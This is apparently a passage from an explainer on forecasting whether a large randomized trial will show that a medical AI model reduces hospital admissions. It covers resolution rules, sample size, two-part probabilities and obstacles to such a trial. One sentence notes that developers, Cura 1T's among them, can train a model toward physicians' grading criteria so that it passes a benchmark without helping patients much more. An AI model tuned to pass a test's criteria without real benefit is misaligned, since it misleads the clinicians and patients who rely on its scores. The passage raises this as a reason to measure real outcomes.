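To count, a trial must randomly assign patients or clinics to reviews with or without a model that dates from 2026 or later. The researchers must register 90-day admissions as the main outcome before enrolling anyone, include at least 30,000 patients and publish in a peer-reviewed journal by 31 December 2030. The answer is yes if every value in the 95% confidence interval for the difference in admission rates is a reduction. Only the first qualifying trial counts, judged from its journal article and registry entry.

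Such a trial must be large because few patients are admitted. If 10% of patients in the comparison group were admitted, a trial would need about 27,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 9% in the other group. It would need more if it assigned whole clinics rather than individual patients to each group, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results.

Forecasters should give one probability that a qualifying trial will appear and another that, if one appears, it will show a benefit. Suppose one forecaster puts these at 40% and 30%, and another at 20% and 60%. Both give a 12% chance of a trial that shows a benefit, although the second forecaster is twice as confident that the model helps patients. If no trial appears, the forecast about benefit is void.

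The outcome question is much harder to resolve than the benchmark question. Organisers can run a benchmark in days, while a trial needs funding, approval, thousands of patients and years of work. The developer may replace the model during the trial. Doctors in the comparison group may also consult chatbots on their own, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

The answer would be more useful, however. Developers can train a model towards physicians' criteria, as Cura 1T's developers did, so a model could pass 80% without helping patients much more. Admissions would fall only if the model found real problems, doctors acted on them and patients did better as a result. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* notes that most trials so far rely on simulated cases, so they can't show this.

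If the trial found no reduction, the cause could be poor advice, doctors who ignored good advice, or chatbot use in the comparison group. The researchers should therefore record what the model recommended, what each doctor changed and which other AI tools the doctors used.
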